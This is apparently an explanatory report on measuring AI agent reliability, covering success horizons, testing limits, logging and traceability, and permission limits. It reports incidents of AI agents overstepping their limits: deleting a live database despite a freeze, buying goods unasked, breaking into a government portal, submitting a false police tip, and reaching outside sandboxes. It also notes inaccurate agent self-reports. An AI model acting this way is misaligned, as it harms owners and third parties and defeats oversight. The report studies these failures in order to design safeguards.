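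Horizons may also be shorter in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated 80% horizons with data on AI use inside two companies. The extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because the extrapolations were not METR measurements and the companies' tasks were different. But even a much smaller gap would matter to someone planning to hand over a day's work to an AI system.

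### From 50% to 99%

A 50% success rate is far too low for most unsupervised work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate horizons at higher success rates. The model assumes a constant hazard, meaning that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, however far into the task it is. Success then declines like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon T₅₀ as its half-life:

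S(t) = 2^(−t / T₅₀)

The horizon for a required success rate p is ln(p) / ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. The ratio of the logarithms is 0.32 for 80% and about 0.014 for 99%. An agent with a 12-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of nearly four hours at 80% and about ten minutes at 99%.

The constant-hazard model initially seemed to fit METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. It predicts that a system's 80% horizon will be about a third as long as its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. But measured 80% horizons tend to be shorter than the model predicts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on the method, found that they were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For GPT-5, tdo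 (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relays an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which gives a ratio of 0.18.

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), revised the hypothesis after Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve to the data. This curve, S(t) = exp(−(t / λ)^k), has a constant hazard when k is 1 and a falling one when k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates were significantly below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. For a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the two versions give:

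| Required success rate | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 h 52 min | 1 h 49 min |
| 90% | 1 h 49 min | 31 min |
| 99% | 10 min | 37 seconds |

METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve but predicts a 99% horizon about 20 times as long, so Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR does not publish 99% horizons. Estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

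Even the apparent fall in hazard may come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose that, for a given agent, half the tasks of every length have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of ten hours. Average success is about 72% on one-hour tasks and 25% on ten-hour tasks. A constant hazard fitted to the one-hour result would predict only 4% at ten hours, so the hazard appears to fall even though it is constant within every task. Ord mentioned this possibility in 2025, and Zhao proved that no curve of success against task length, however precisely measured, can rule out a hazard that rises during a task.

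Repeated runs are more informative because they show how much tasks differ in difficulty. Zhao reanalysed METR's runs and found no evidence of a falling hazard, and some evidence of a rising one for several leading models. This result assumes that the start of a long task is as hard as a whole short task, which was not true of the arithmetic chains.

The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

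Ord's model is still useful as a warning that the jobs an agent can complete 99% of the time are far shorter than those it can complete 50% of the time, but it is a poor basis for deciding how long a job to give an agent. An owner can test a job length more directly by running the agent on a few hundred jobs of that length.

### Why testing alone can't establish very low failure rates

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini set out the classic argument about how much testing it takes to show that failures are rare in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). Regulators expect some aircraft systems to fail catastrophically less than once per billion flying hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single system running continuously.

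Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much confidence a record without failures justifies. If a system has run for T hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, its chance of surviving another s hours is T / (T + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of surviving 1,000 more but only one chance in 1,001 of surviving a million. Greater confidence requires other evidence, such as a mathematical proof or experience with similar products. They examined several kinds of such evidence and doubted that it could justify the additional confidence needed.

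Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied similar reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the RAND Corporation. The death rate on American roads was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. A fleet of driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because it requires observing nearly 100 deaths.

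Unlike a car, a software agent can run as thousands of copies at once. If a test costs 50 cents, 30,000 trials cost $15,000, which many companies could afford. Three million trials, enough to bound the failure rate at one in a million if none fail, would cost $1.5 million, excluding the cost of checking the results. Realism is a bigger obstacle than cost, because cheap trials take place in simulations, and a clean record there bounds only the failure rate in the simulation. The results are evidence about real use only if the simulation includes the rare situations that cause real failures, and its designers may never have thought of them.

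### Waymo's record

By September 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis had driven 127 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, and their safety record can be compared with that of human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), analysed the miles up to January of that year. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury than the human benchmark, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. The interval is wide because such crashes are rare even among human drivers, but the whole interval indicates fewer crashes than the benchmark.

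Deaths are too rare to compare in the same way. At the rate in the RAND study, human drivers would have been involved in about 1.4 deaths over 127 million miles. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had about a 25% chance of recording no deaths over that distance. A fatal crash may also have nothing to do with the driving system. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died.

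Waymo's own researchers made the comparison, although the company publishes the underlying crash data. It covers a few cities with mostly mild weather and excludes freeways. The results for serious crashes are more trustworthy than those for minor ones, because people often fail to report minor crashes and the human benchmark has to be corrected for this. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober person in a new car would presumably crash less often than the benchmark suggests.

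Clustered failures make such comparisons even less certain. In older records of Waymo test cars leaving autonomous mode, Pan and colleagues found that events per mile appeared to fall by about 2% a month. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent, and once the survey adjusted for this, the trend was no longer distinguishable from zero.

The finding on serious injuries is still strong evidence that Waymo's cars were safer than average human drivers on those streets. Establishing this took tens of millions of miles, even though serious injuries are much more common than deaths. Few owners of AI agents have comparable evidence, because it requires a record of how much work the agent has done, a reliable count of its failures and a human failure rate for the same work.

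### A model that changes every few weeks

Waymo's miles come from many software versions, and a company that rents its model from a supplier may have the same problem more severely. Suppose the company's agent handles 1,000 cases a week and the supplier replaces the model every four weeks. Each version handles 4,000 cases, so even with no failures, the company can show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,300. If evidence from earlier versions doesn't count, the company can never show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 from live use.

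Pooling a year's work gives 52,000 cases. If none of them failed, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 17,000, but this applies to the average across the year's 13 versions. The newest version handled only a thirteenth of the cases, so its failure rate could be several times the average and still be consistent with a record of no failures.

Developers intend each release to outperform the last, but that intention isn't evidence that it will. In Toloka's comparison, for example, GPT-5.6 had a lower pass rate than GPT-5.5. Mishra and colleagues rely on this intention when they describe AI systems as "better than new" after a repair. Pan and colleagues propose a stricter rule, which is to retest whatever a change affects.

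A compromise is to give old cases less weight than new ones. If each of the 48,000 earlier cases counts as a quarter of a new one, the owner has the equivalent of 16,000 clean cases, including the new ones, and a bound of about 1 in 5,300. Reaching 1 in 10,000 would require a weight of at least 0.54. The weight can't be calculated from these counts. The owner has to assume how closely the new version resembles the old ones, and the bound depends heavily on that assumption.

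Replaying old cases can test that assumption. The new version can fail where the old one succeeded only if the two behave differently, so its failure rate can't exceed the old version's rate plus the rate at which they disagree. If the owner replays 30,000 logged cases and finds no meaningful disagreement, most of the old evidence carries over. The method works much better for a system that sorts documents than for an agent. GPT-5.5's runs on τ-bench disagree 11% of the time even without an update, and at that rate people would have to examine about 3,300 of the 30,000 cases. An agent's actions also change what happens next, and a log doesn't contain the reply a customer would have given to a different question.

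After an update, evidence about the parts of a system that did not change remains more useful. If separate software blocks every refund above $500, its record doesn't depend on which model requested the refund, though a new model may attempt workarounds that the old one never did. The owner of a frequently updated system can therefore support a strong claim about the largest possible loss much sooner than one about how often the model is wrong.

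## Traceability: whether what a system did can be reconstructed

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records what a system did. People depend on it to notice failures, since unnoticed ones are missing from the failure rate, and to work out how failures happened, since they are otherwise hard to fix.

A system can be transparent or monitored without being traceable. An airline may publish which model its refund agent uses and where the agent is weak, but keep no record of individual refunds. Its staff may monitor refund totals on a screen but delete the figures every night. Explainability concerns why a system produced an output, which a record of events may not reveal. Auditability requires more than traceability, because an outsider must be able to obtain the records, compare them with a stated rule and trust that nobody has altered them. If the airline's engineers can edit the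 log, they may be able to trace every refund, but an auditor has little reason to trust the records.

### A disputed refund

Suppose a customer complains that a $620 refund never arrived. The payment system shows that the money went out on 3 March, to a card the customer doesn't recognise. Staff use the payment's task number to find the agent's log, which shows that the agent sent the money to that card at step 9. A supervisor had approved the refund at step 8, as the airline requires for refunds above $500, but the approval screen showed only the amount. The card number came from step 4, when the agent searched the customer database by name, found two profiles and used the first.

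The customer's opening message included a booking reference, which would have identified the right profile. Staff then compare the agent's instructions with the previous version and find that an edit on 2 March removed a line telling it to search by booking reference. The airline now knows whom to repay, what to fix and which other refunds to check.

This takes seven kinds of information, and losing any one of them leaves a different question open.

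| Missing from the record | What the airline can no longer establish |
|---|---|
| Input | Whether the customer gave a booking reference |
| Model and prompt version | Whether the edit of 2 March affected this refund, and which others it affected |
| Tool calls and results | Whether the database returned one wrong profile or the agent chose wrongly between two |
| Identity | Which agent or employee sent the payment, and on which customer's behalf |
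| Permission in force | Whether the agent was allowed that day to pay a card other than the one used for the booking |
| Approvals | Whether a supervisor agreed, and to what |
| Changes to outside systems | Whether the payment went through, and where the money is now |

Researchers who study failures record only some of these fields. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TraceElephant, a collection of failed agent runs. Each record contains the task, the agents' configuration and the system's design. For every step, it also contains the acting agent, its full input, its output and any tool calls with their results. These fields are useful for debugging, but they don't include approvals or the permission in force, which an owner needs to judge whether an agent was allowed to act as it did.

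The access an agent has can also differ from the access someone meant to give it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models' instructions told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anyone who read only the instructions would have misjudged what the models could reach, so a record should include the access settings in effect.

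### What the log leaves unexplained

Even a complete log of the refund wouldn't show why the agent used the first profile instead of asking the customer. The edit to its instructions is a plausible cause, which staff could test by replaying step 4 50 times with each version. If the agent picks the right profile 50 times with the old version and 30 times with the new one, the edit almost certainly caused the difference. This test works only if the same model is still available, and the supplier may have withdrawn it.

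An agent's own account of what it did is a new output, produced after the event, and may be wrong even if nothing in the system is deceptive. In Epoch AI's October test, for example, GPT-6 Astra's report would have led readers to blame the models it was studying for missing answers that Astra's own text limit had caused.

For this reason, software outside the agent should write the log, and the agent should not be able to change it. Chen and colleagues used a program that intercepted and recorded every request to the model and every response, without altering the agents. They argue that a record of the information each agent had when it made a decision matters more than a record of its written reasoning.

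### Three measures

The simplest measure of traceability is the share of actions with complete records. The total number of actions must come from a source other than the log. If the payment system lists 1,000 refunds by the agent, and the log has entries for 980 of them, 931 of which are complete, the share is 93.1%. The log alone would give 95%, because the 20 refunds with no entry would be missing from the total.

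Long tasks are harder to record completely. If each action has a 99% chance of a complete record, independently of the others, only about 82% of 20-action tasks have complete records. In practice the gaps probably cluster, for instance where one supplier's tool returns no details. More tasks then have complete records, but that tool's failures are very hard to trace.

A field in a record can also be filled in but useless, like the version number of a prompt that nobody archived. A stricter test is to pick finished tasks at random and have someone who wasn't involved reconstruct them from the records alone.

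Time from failure to detection shows whether anyone uses the records. Measuring the time from detection to notification separately helps, because an owner can find a failure quickly but be slow to tell the people it affects. Accuracy in finding the step that caused a failure shows whether the records are good enough for diagnosis, and researchers have tested this in some detail.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

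Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether AI models could do this work. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, three experts marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step at which a correct action would have made the run succeed. This took them 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log, and each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their annotations.

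GPT-4o was then tested against the experts' answers. When given the whole log at once, it identified the right agent 53.5% of the time. The best method for finding the decisive step was to go through the log one step at a time and stop at the first apparent mistake, but this was right only 14.2% of the time. Random guessing would have scored nearly 12% on the same average. On logs of more than about 90 steps, accuracy was close to zero.

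The guesses were more useful in aggregate than for individual failures. In the one system with enough failures to compare, the agent GPT-4o most often picked as the cause was also the experts' most frequent choice. That helps a developer decide which agent to improve first, but it doesn't settle an individual customer's dispute.

Part of the difficulty was that the logs contained the agents' outputs but not their inputs. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers can't reliably identify the cause of at least 21% of the Who&When failures from such logs. They tested the effect of missing information on TraceElephant's 220 failures, using an AI investigator that could search the log. With the full record, it found the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. Without the inputs and the description of the system, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. Adding the ability to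 rerun the system from suspect steps to the full record raised step accuracy only from 30% to 33%.

In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) removed one group of fields at a time, much as in the refund example. They generated 216 runs with a planted fault and 96 without one. In each faulty run, a component selected the wrong record early on, and the error had no visible effect until a later component updated that record. Five models then had to decide whether a run had failed and find the step where the fault began.

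With the full log, the models found the step where the failure originated in 34% to 97% of the faulty runs. Zhu and Pu then kept only the fields that map directly onto OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for software logs. The models still detected nearly every failure, but they found its origin at most 0.5% of the time. A company that keeps only these fields could therefore detect failures reliably but almost never be able to explain them.

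In a separate test on 144 of the faulty runs, hiding only the early decision reduced accuracy to zero for all five models. The test's design partly explains this result, because the faults came in pairs that looked identical once the decision was hidden, so even a perfect reader could have got only half of them right. But content also mattered in 218 natural failures from TraceElephant, where the same models found the decisive step in 10% to 24% of cases with the full log and in none with the content blanked out.

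These results show a problem with the usual answer to privacy concerns, which is to log less. A full record of the refund contains the customer's messages and card details, but blanking out all such content would make the cause almost impossible to find. Removing only selected fields does less damage. When Zhu and Pu hid tool inputs and changes of state but kept the decisions, the models still found the origin in 81% to 100% of cases. For the refund, the log could hold an internal profile number and the last four digits of the card, with the customer's name in a separate store that few people can open. It is less certain that such a log would be enough for natural failures, since planted faults are all of one kind.

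Some faults leave evidence that fits more than one cause. Zhu and Pu built logs that were identical for two origins and told AI models to answer that the evidence was insufficient in such cases. On the more detailed of these logs, Claude Opus 5 still named a single origin 12.5% of the time, GPT-5.5 did so 87.5% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max always did. Telling the models to rule out alternatives before answering helped the Claude and GPT models but not the other two. An incident report written by an AI model may therefore confidently name one cause when the log fits two.

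### Longer runs and disagreement among people

Real tasks can be much longer than those in Who&When. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 recorded steps. The decisive error typically came 48 steps before the end. In one run, an agent planning a trip treated the price of one night's lodging as the price for two. Later checks corrected a different mistake in the budget but not this one.

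With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a fairly small model, the best of six methods found the exact step in 24.1% of the failures and came within five steps in 37.4%. The method summarises stretches of the log to find suspicious steps, then rereads the original text of those steps and checks whether each error came from an earlier instruction. On a 200-run subset, it found the exact step 30% of the time with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3. Stronger models released since then may do better.

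People find this hard too. When two of the 22 annotators, all master's or doctoral students in computer science, independently examined the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of cases, their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts then reviewed the disagreements, so the final answers should be better than any one student's, but some of a model's apparent errors may still be cases on which competent people would disagree.

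Different definitions of the decisive step add to the disagreement. Under the Who&When definition, the decisive step in the refund case is step 4, where the agent used the wrong profile. TraceElephant instead uses the point at which failure becomes inevitable, and assigns responsibility to a later checker whose job was to catch the error. Under that definition, the decisive step is the approval at step 8 if checking the card was part of the supervisor's job. The two answers suggest different remedies, a better search or a better approval screen, and the airline may well want both.

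An airline can measure how accurately its staff find faults by planting some in a test copy of its system, but the results will probably overstate how well staff can trace natural failures. The models that found up to 97% of the planted faults found no more than 24% of the decisive steps in natural failures.

### How long failures go unnoticed

Two cases from 2026 show how long a failure can remain undetected or unreported. In July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, where it had been labelled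 as spam and had gone no further.

CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"...* (2026) dates Anthropic's notice to 7 October, 81 days after the tip. (The wrongful submission of sensitive forms is one of four kinds of behaviour covered in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).)

The police had the tip all along, but Anthropic had the information that connected it to Claude. Divided records are a common problem for agents, because the model, the tools and the affected website often belong to different organisations. The refund was easier to trace because the payment carried a task number that also appeared in the agent's log. If everything an agent submitted carried such a number and the name of its operator, the recipient could at least ask the right company. The operator's software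 should add these details, so that they don't depend on the agent identifying itself honestly.

The other case was more serious. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents that the government tabled in parliament:

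- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach, after a review covering billions of agent runs.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tip-offs from the public.
- On 11 September, almost 36 hours later, the agency's staff noticed the email.
- On 15 September, they confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability.

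Detection therefore took at most 54 days, and OpenAI then took at least 29 more to notify the agency. Better log scanning could shorten detection but not the notification delay, because OpenAI had already recorded the breach by then. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports the prime minister's complaint about the delay.

When OpenAI emailed the agency, its records were detailed enough for it to report that the agent had read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. It also said it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records. That statement is reassuring only to the extent that the log was complete, which the agency could not judge from the email alone.

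Both companies' agents produce so many logs that people can read only a tiny part of them. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts for unauthorised access, but missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. It found them in August while preparing material for the evaluator METR, and they contained an incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. At the pace of the Who&When experts, people would have needed more than four million hours to read the selected transcripts.

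Checking a sample of the discarded transcripts would give little reassurance about rare incidents. If reviewers found no incidents in a sample of 300, a rate of about 1% would still be plausible by the rule of three, which is 4.7 million of the 472 million transcripts the filter discarded. Review is more manageable for an airline, which can have people check every refund above a certain amount and a random sample of the rest.

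### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, with a level of traceability appropriate to their purpose. The logs must capture events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and that help the provider and users monitor the system.

The article lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the inputs that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the provider has to work out which events are relevant, so a log could arguably comply without recording the prompt version or what an approver saw on the screen.

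These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists record-keeping under Article 12 among the duties whose dates the Commission proposed to change. The amendments are now in force, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's Annex III, which covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for Annex I, which covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An airline's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

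Once the duties apply, other articles of the Act will require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Six months would have been long enough for the Philadelphia tip and the Medicare breach, but might not have been for the January incident. Anthropic found that incident in August at the earliest, and by then a company that kept its logs for only six months could have deleted the evidence.

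## Authority limits: what a system may do and how far a failure can spread

Authority limits restrict the damage an agent can do, whereas a log only helps people find out what it did. Some limits exist only as instructions to the agent, while software outside the agent enforces others. Only the enforced limits still hold when the agent ignores its instructions.

### Capability, instructions and permissions

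An agent's capability is what it is able to do. Its instructions are what people have told it to do or avoid. Its permissions are what the surrounding systems let it do, given the accounts, files and tools it can reach. These are easy to confuse. For example, someone might assume that an agent can't change a database because it was told not to.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr's account. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters.

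The agent deleted the database against its instructions, but its permissions allowed it to. Lemkin, the user, hadn't realized that the development and live versions shared a single database, which the agent could access directly. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his conclusion that "There is no way to enforce a code freeze" in apps like Replit. By his account, the agent broke the freeze again seconds later.

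Most of the public account comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, but Fortune's *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, saying "Unacceptable and should never be possible". The agent told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he tried a rollback and it worked. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described rollbacks that included database changes.

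Replit has since enforced the limit, and its current documentation describes separate development and production databases. The agent can edit the development database but can only read a copy of the live data. When the user publishes a new version, the software flags any change that could delete data and waits for the user's approval. An agent that ignored every instruction could therefore destroy test data, but it could destroy live data only if the user approved the change. This protection covers the production database that Replit manages. If an app's owner has also connected it to another database, the owner has to check which one holds the live data.

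In early 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery, and the agent bought a dozen without being asked to. According to his account, republished by the NZ Herald, Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then went to the delivery service Instacart and bought a dozen there for $13.19. Fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database (*Incident 1028*). Fowler had logged in so that Operator could search, without considering that this also gave it access to saved credit cards.

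Futurism quotes OpenAI's rule that Operator "should ask for approval" before any significant action, such as submitting an order. OpenAI told Fowler that it was examining why Operator occasionally didn't ask. Apparently nothing outside the agent stopped the purchase when Operator failed to ask. According to AARP, OpenAI's later ChatGPT agent also asks before making a purchase, and OpenAI trained it to refuse bank transfers. Training can make unwanted purchases rarer, but Operator could not have made this one if the account had no saved card.

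### Kinds of limit

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, 1975) set out the rule of least privilege, under which every program and user has only the permissions they need for the job. An agent that compares egg prices needs to read web pages but doesn't need to buy anything, so it should have no way to pay.

Permissions can be narrowed in several ways, and each leaves a gap:

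| Limit | Example for a refund agent | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Scope cap | It can open only the current customer's booking | It can still change that booking wrongly |
| Cap per action | Payment software rejects refunds above $100 | Many small refunds can add up |
| Total cap | Payment software stops at $12,000 a day | Genuine customers wait once the money runs out |
| Approval threshold | Refunds above $100 need a supervisor's approval | The supervisor may approve a bad refund |
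| Time-limited credential | Access to the payment system expires after each case | The agent can do damage before it expires |

A credential, such as a password or a digital key, proves to a system that an agent may use it. Suppose a coding agent needs to change a live database for two hours a month. A permanent credential exposes the database all month, while one that expires after each session exposes it less than 0.3% of the time. SaaStr now recommends giving agents access to live data only with explicit, temporary authorisation.

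Most agents also act on someone else's behalf, which is called delegated authority. Ideally, an agent can do only what the task requires and the person is allowed to do. Logging an agent in to a personal account gives it too much access, because it can then do anything the account's owner can. A company's own agent can have more access than the customer it is serving. If a refund agent can open every booking and a customer asks about a stranger's flight, only the agent's judgement keeps the stranger's booking private. It is safer for the booking system to check each request against the customer's rights instead of the agent's.

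How strict a limit should be depends largely on whether people can reverse the action, and that may depend on how soon they notice it. Replit keeps a removed production database for seven days and then deletes it permanently, so an owner who notices on the eighth day can't recover it. Other actions are irreversible from the start, such as emailing a customer's medical details to a stranger. People who have to approve everything tend to stop reading the requests, so it makes sense to reserve approvals mainly for irreversible actions.

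Containment means keeping the effects of a failure within known and acceptable limits. It often fails because two systems share a resource that their owners assume is separate. Under Replit's older system, copying an app also copied its database connection, so the original and the copy used the same database. A deletion by either app could have destroyed the other's data, however careful the other's owner was. Replit shut down these shared databases in June 2026.

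### Measuring violations and losses

The rate of out-of-scope actions is the share of an agent's actions that exceed its authority. Evaluators should state whether they count actions or tasks, because the share of tasks with a violation is usually higher than the share of actions. The Princeton compliance score counts tasks. Evaluators should also count attempts that software blocked. If an agent tries to exceed its refund cap 40 times a day and fails every time, no money is lost, but its owner learns that the agent isn't following the policy.

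Severity is the harm a violation does, measured in money where possible. The expected loss is the number of actions multiplied by the violation rate and the average severity. The largest possible loss is the most an agent could lose within its permissions before someone stops it, and it doesn't depend on how well the agent usually behaves.

Suppose an airline's AI agent pays 10,000 refunds and 0.5% of them violate the airline's policy. If the payment software caps each refund at $100, the 50 violations can't cost more than $5,000 in total. If the cap is only an instruction to the agent, a single violation could cost more than that.

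The $5,000 figure still depends on the violation rate. With an expected 50 violations, chance alone could easily produce 60. A bad edit to the agent's instructions could make all 10,000 refunds wrong, causing a loss of up to $1 million even with the cap on each refund. A malfunctioning agent might also pay refunds that nobody requested, so the total could exceed 10,000 refunds.

A daily cap on total refunds limits how much an agent can lose. If genuine refunds normally come to $8,000 a day, an airline might set the cap at $12,000. Then if every refund the agent issued were wrong and nobody noticed for three days, the airline would lose at most $36,000. This limit doesn't depend on the agent's error rate, so a model update doesn't change it. It does assume that the cap works and that someone notices within three days.

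The calculation also covers only refunds. If the same agent can email customers or export their records, the airline needs separate limits on those actions, and the harm they cause may be hard to express in dollars.

### How often agents overstep

Developers often run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts the files, tools and networks the agents can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2.

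The rate therefore fell by a factor of more than 12 between two versions of Mythos. This shows how much the rate can vary from model to model, and it could rise again in the next version. Suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, so the rate for Mythos 5.2 could be higher in real work.

Siren, an Anthropic evaluation, produced a much higher figure. It gives models routine tasks and places something useful just outside a weakened sandbox. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though they went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models. Anyone quoting an "escape rate" therefore has to specify whether it counts crossing the boundary or misusing what lies beyond it.

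O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a way to report weaknesses, reduced how often the models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. Instructions are therefore worth having, although they can't guarantee that a model will stay inside. A 96% reduction from one case in three would still leave about one in 75, but ordinary work should produce fewer because these scenarios were meant to be tempting.

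Models have also overstepped outside such test environments. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21% of runs, but the sample is small and the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 35%. The released models have safeguards that this one lacked, so the figure does not estimate the rate for ordinary users.

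Anthropic's October 2026 report is more relevant to ordinary users because it covers tasks unrelated to hacking, such as web research and data collection. Claude submitted sensitive forms, ran commands on a server, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on one of its own web tools. In most cases, it could not finish its task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified the US government agencies whose websites were involved. The report describes cases Anthropic found and does not estimate how often they occur.

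Such persistence is useful when the obstacle is a broken link but harmful when it is a deliberate restriction, and an error message may not show which one the agent has met. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report (2026), Anthropic thinks clearer task boundaries might have prevented some of the failures, but that ambiguous tasks come up every day in real use. A restriction probably works better if it comes with an explanation and an acceptable way to give up, such as handing the task to a person.

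Enforced limits can also fail. A misconfiguration connected four of Anthropic's tests to the open internet, and Anthropic said all four came from a single evaluation partner. One faulty configuration can remove the limit from every run that uses it, so failures across those runs are not independent.

An enforced limit is much easier to test than a model's behaviour. The airline can write a short program that requests a refund of $101 and checks that the payment software rejects it. The program needs no AI, costs almost nothing and can run after every update. But it can't find ways around the limit that nobody has thought of, so the airline still needs to check its records for unusual payments.

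### Whether tight limits make agents useless

An agent that has to ask before doing anything important may not save its user much work. When OpenAI launched Operator, Futurism argued that the need for confirmation undermines the idea of an agent that acts for someone. Fowler found the constant pauses for information one of Operator's biggest limitations. O'Rahilly and Kaviani accept the trade-off, writing that each permission makes an agent more useful but also makes its mistakes more harmful.

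How much a limit reduces a system's usefulness depends on which actions it blocks. Replit's agent lost the ability to change live data but can still write code, edit a test database and read a copy of the live one, which is enough for most of the work of building an app. Users now have to correct live records by hand, which seems a minor inconvenience. A ban on all database changes would have protected the live data equally well but made the agent nearly useless for building the app.

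Some limits cost more than they save. Suppose that, of 10,000 refund requests, 8,000 are for $100 or less, 1,500 are for between $100 and $500, and 500 are larger. Raising the airline's cap from $100 to $500 would spare staff 1,500 cases, saving $7,500 at $5 each. If the agent makes mistakes in 0.5% of those cases and each mistake costs the full $500, the airline loses $3,750. The $100 cap is therefore too strict if we count only everyday errors.

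The airline might keep it anyway to limit losses from fraud. Without it, fraudsters who learned how to fool the agent could take five times as much per refund, and the airline would have to raise the daily cap to make room for larger genuine refunds. The decision depends on how much the airline is willing to pay to reduce a loss that is less likely than everyday errors but larger.

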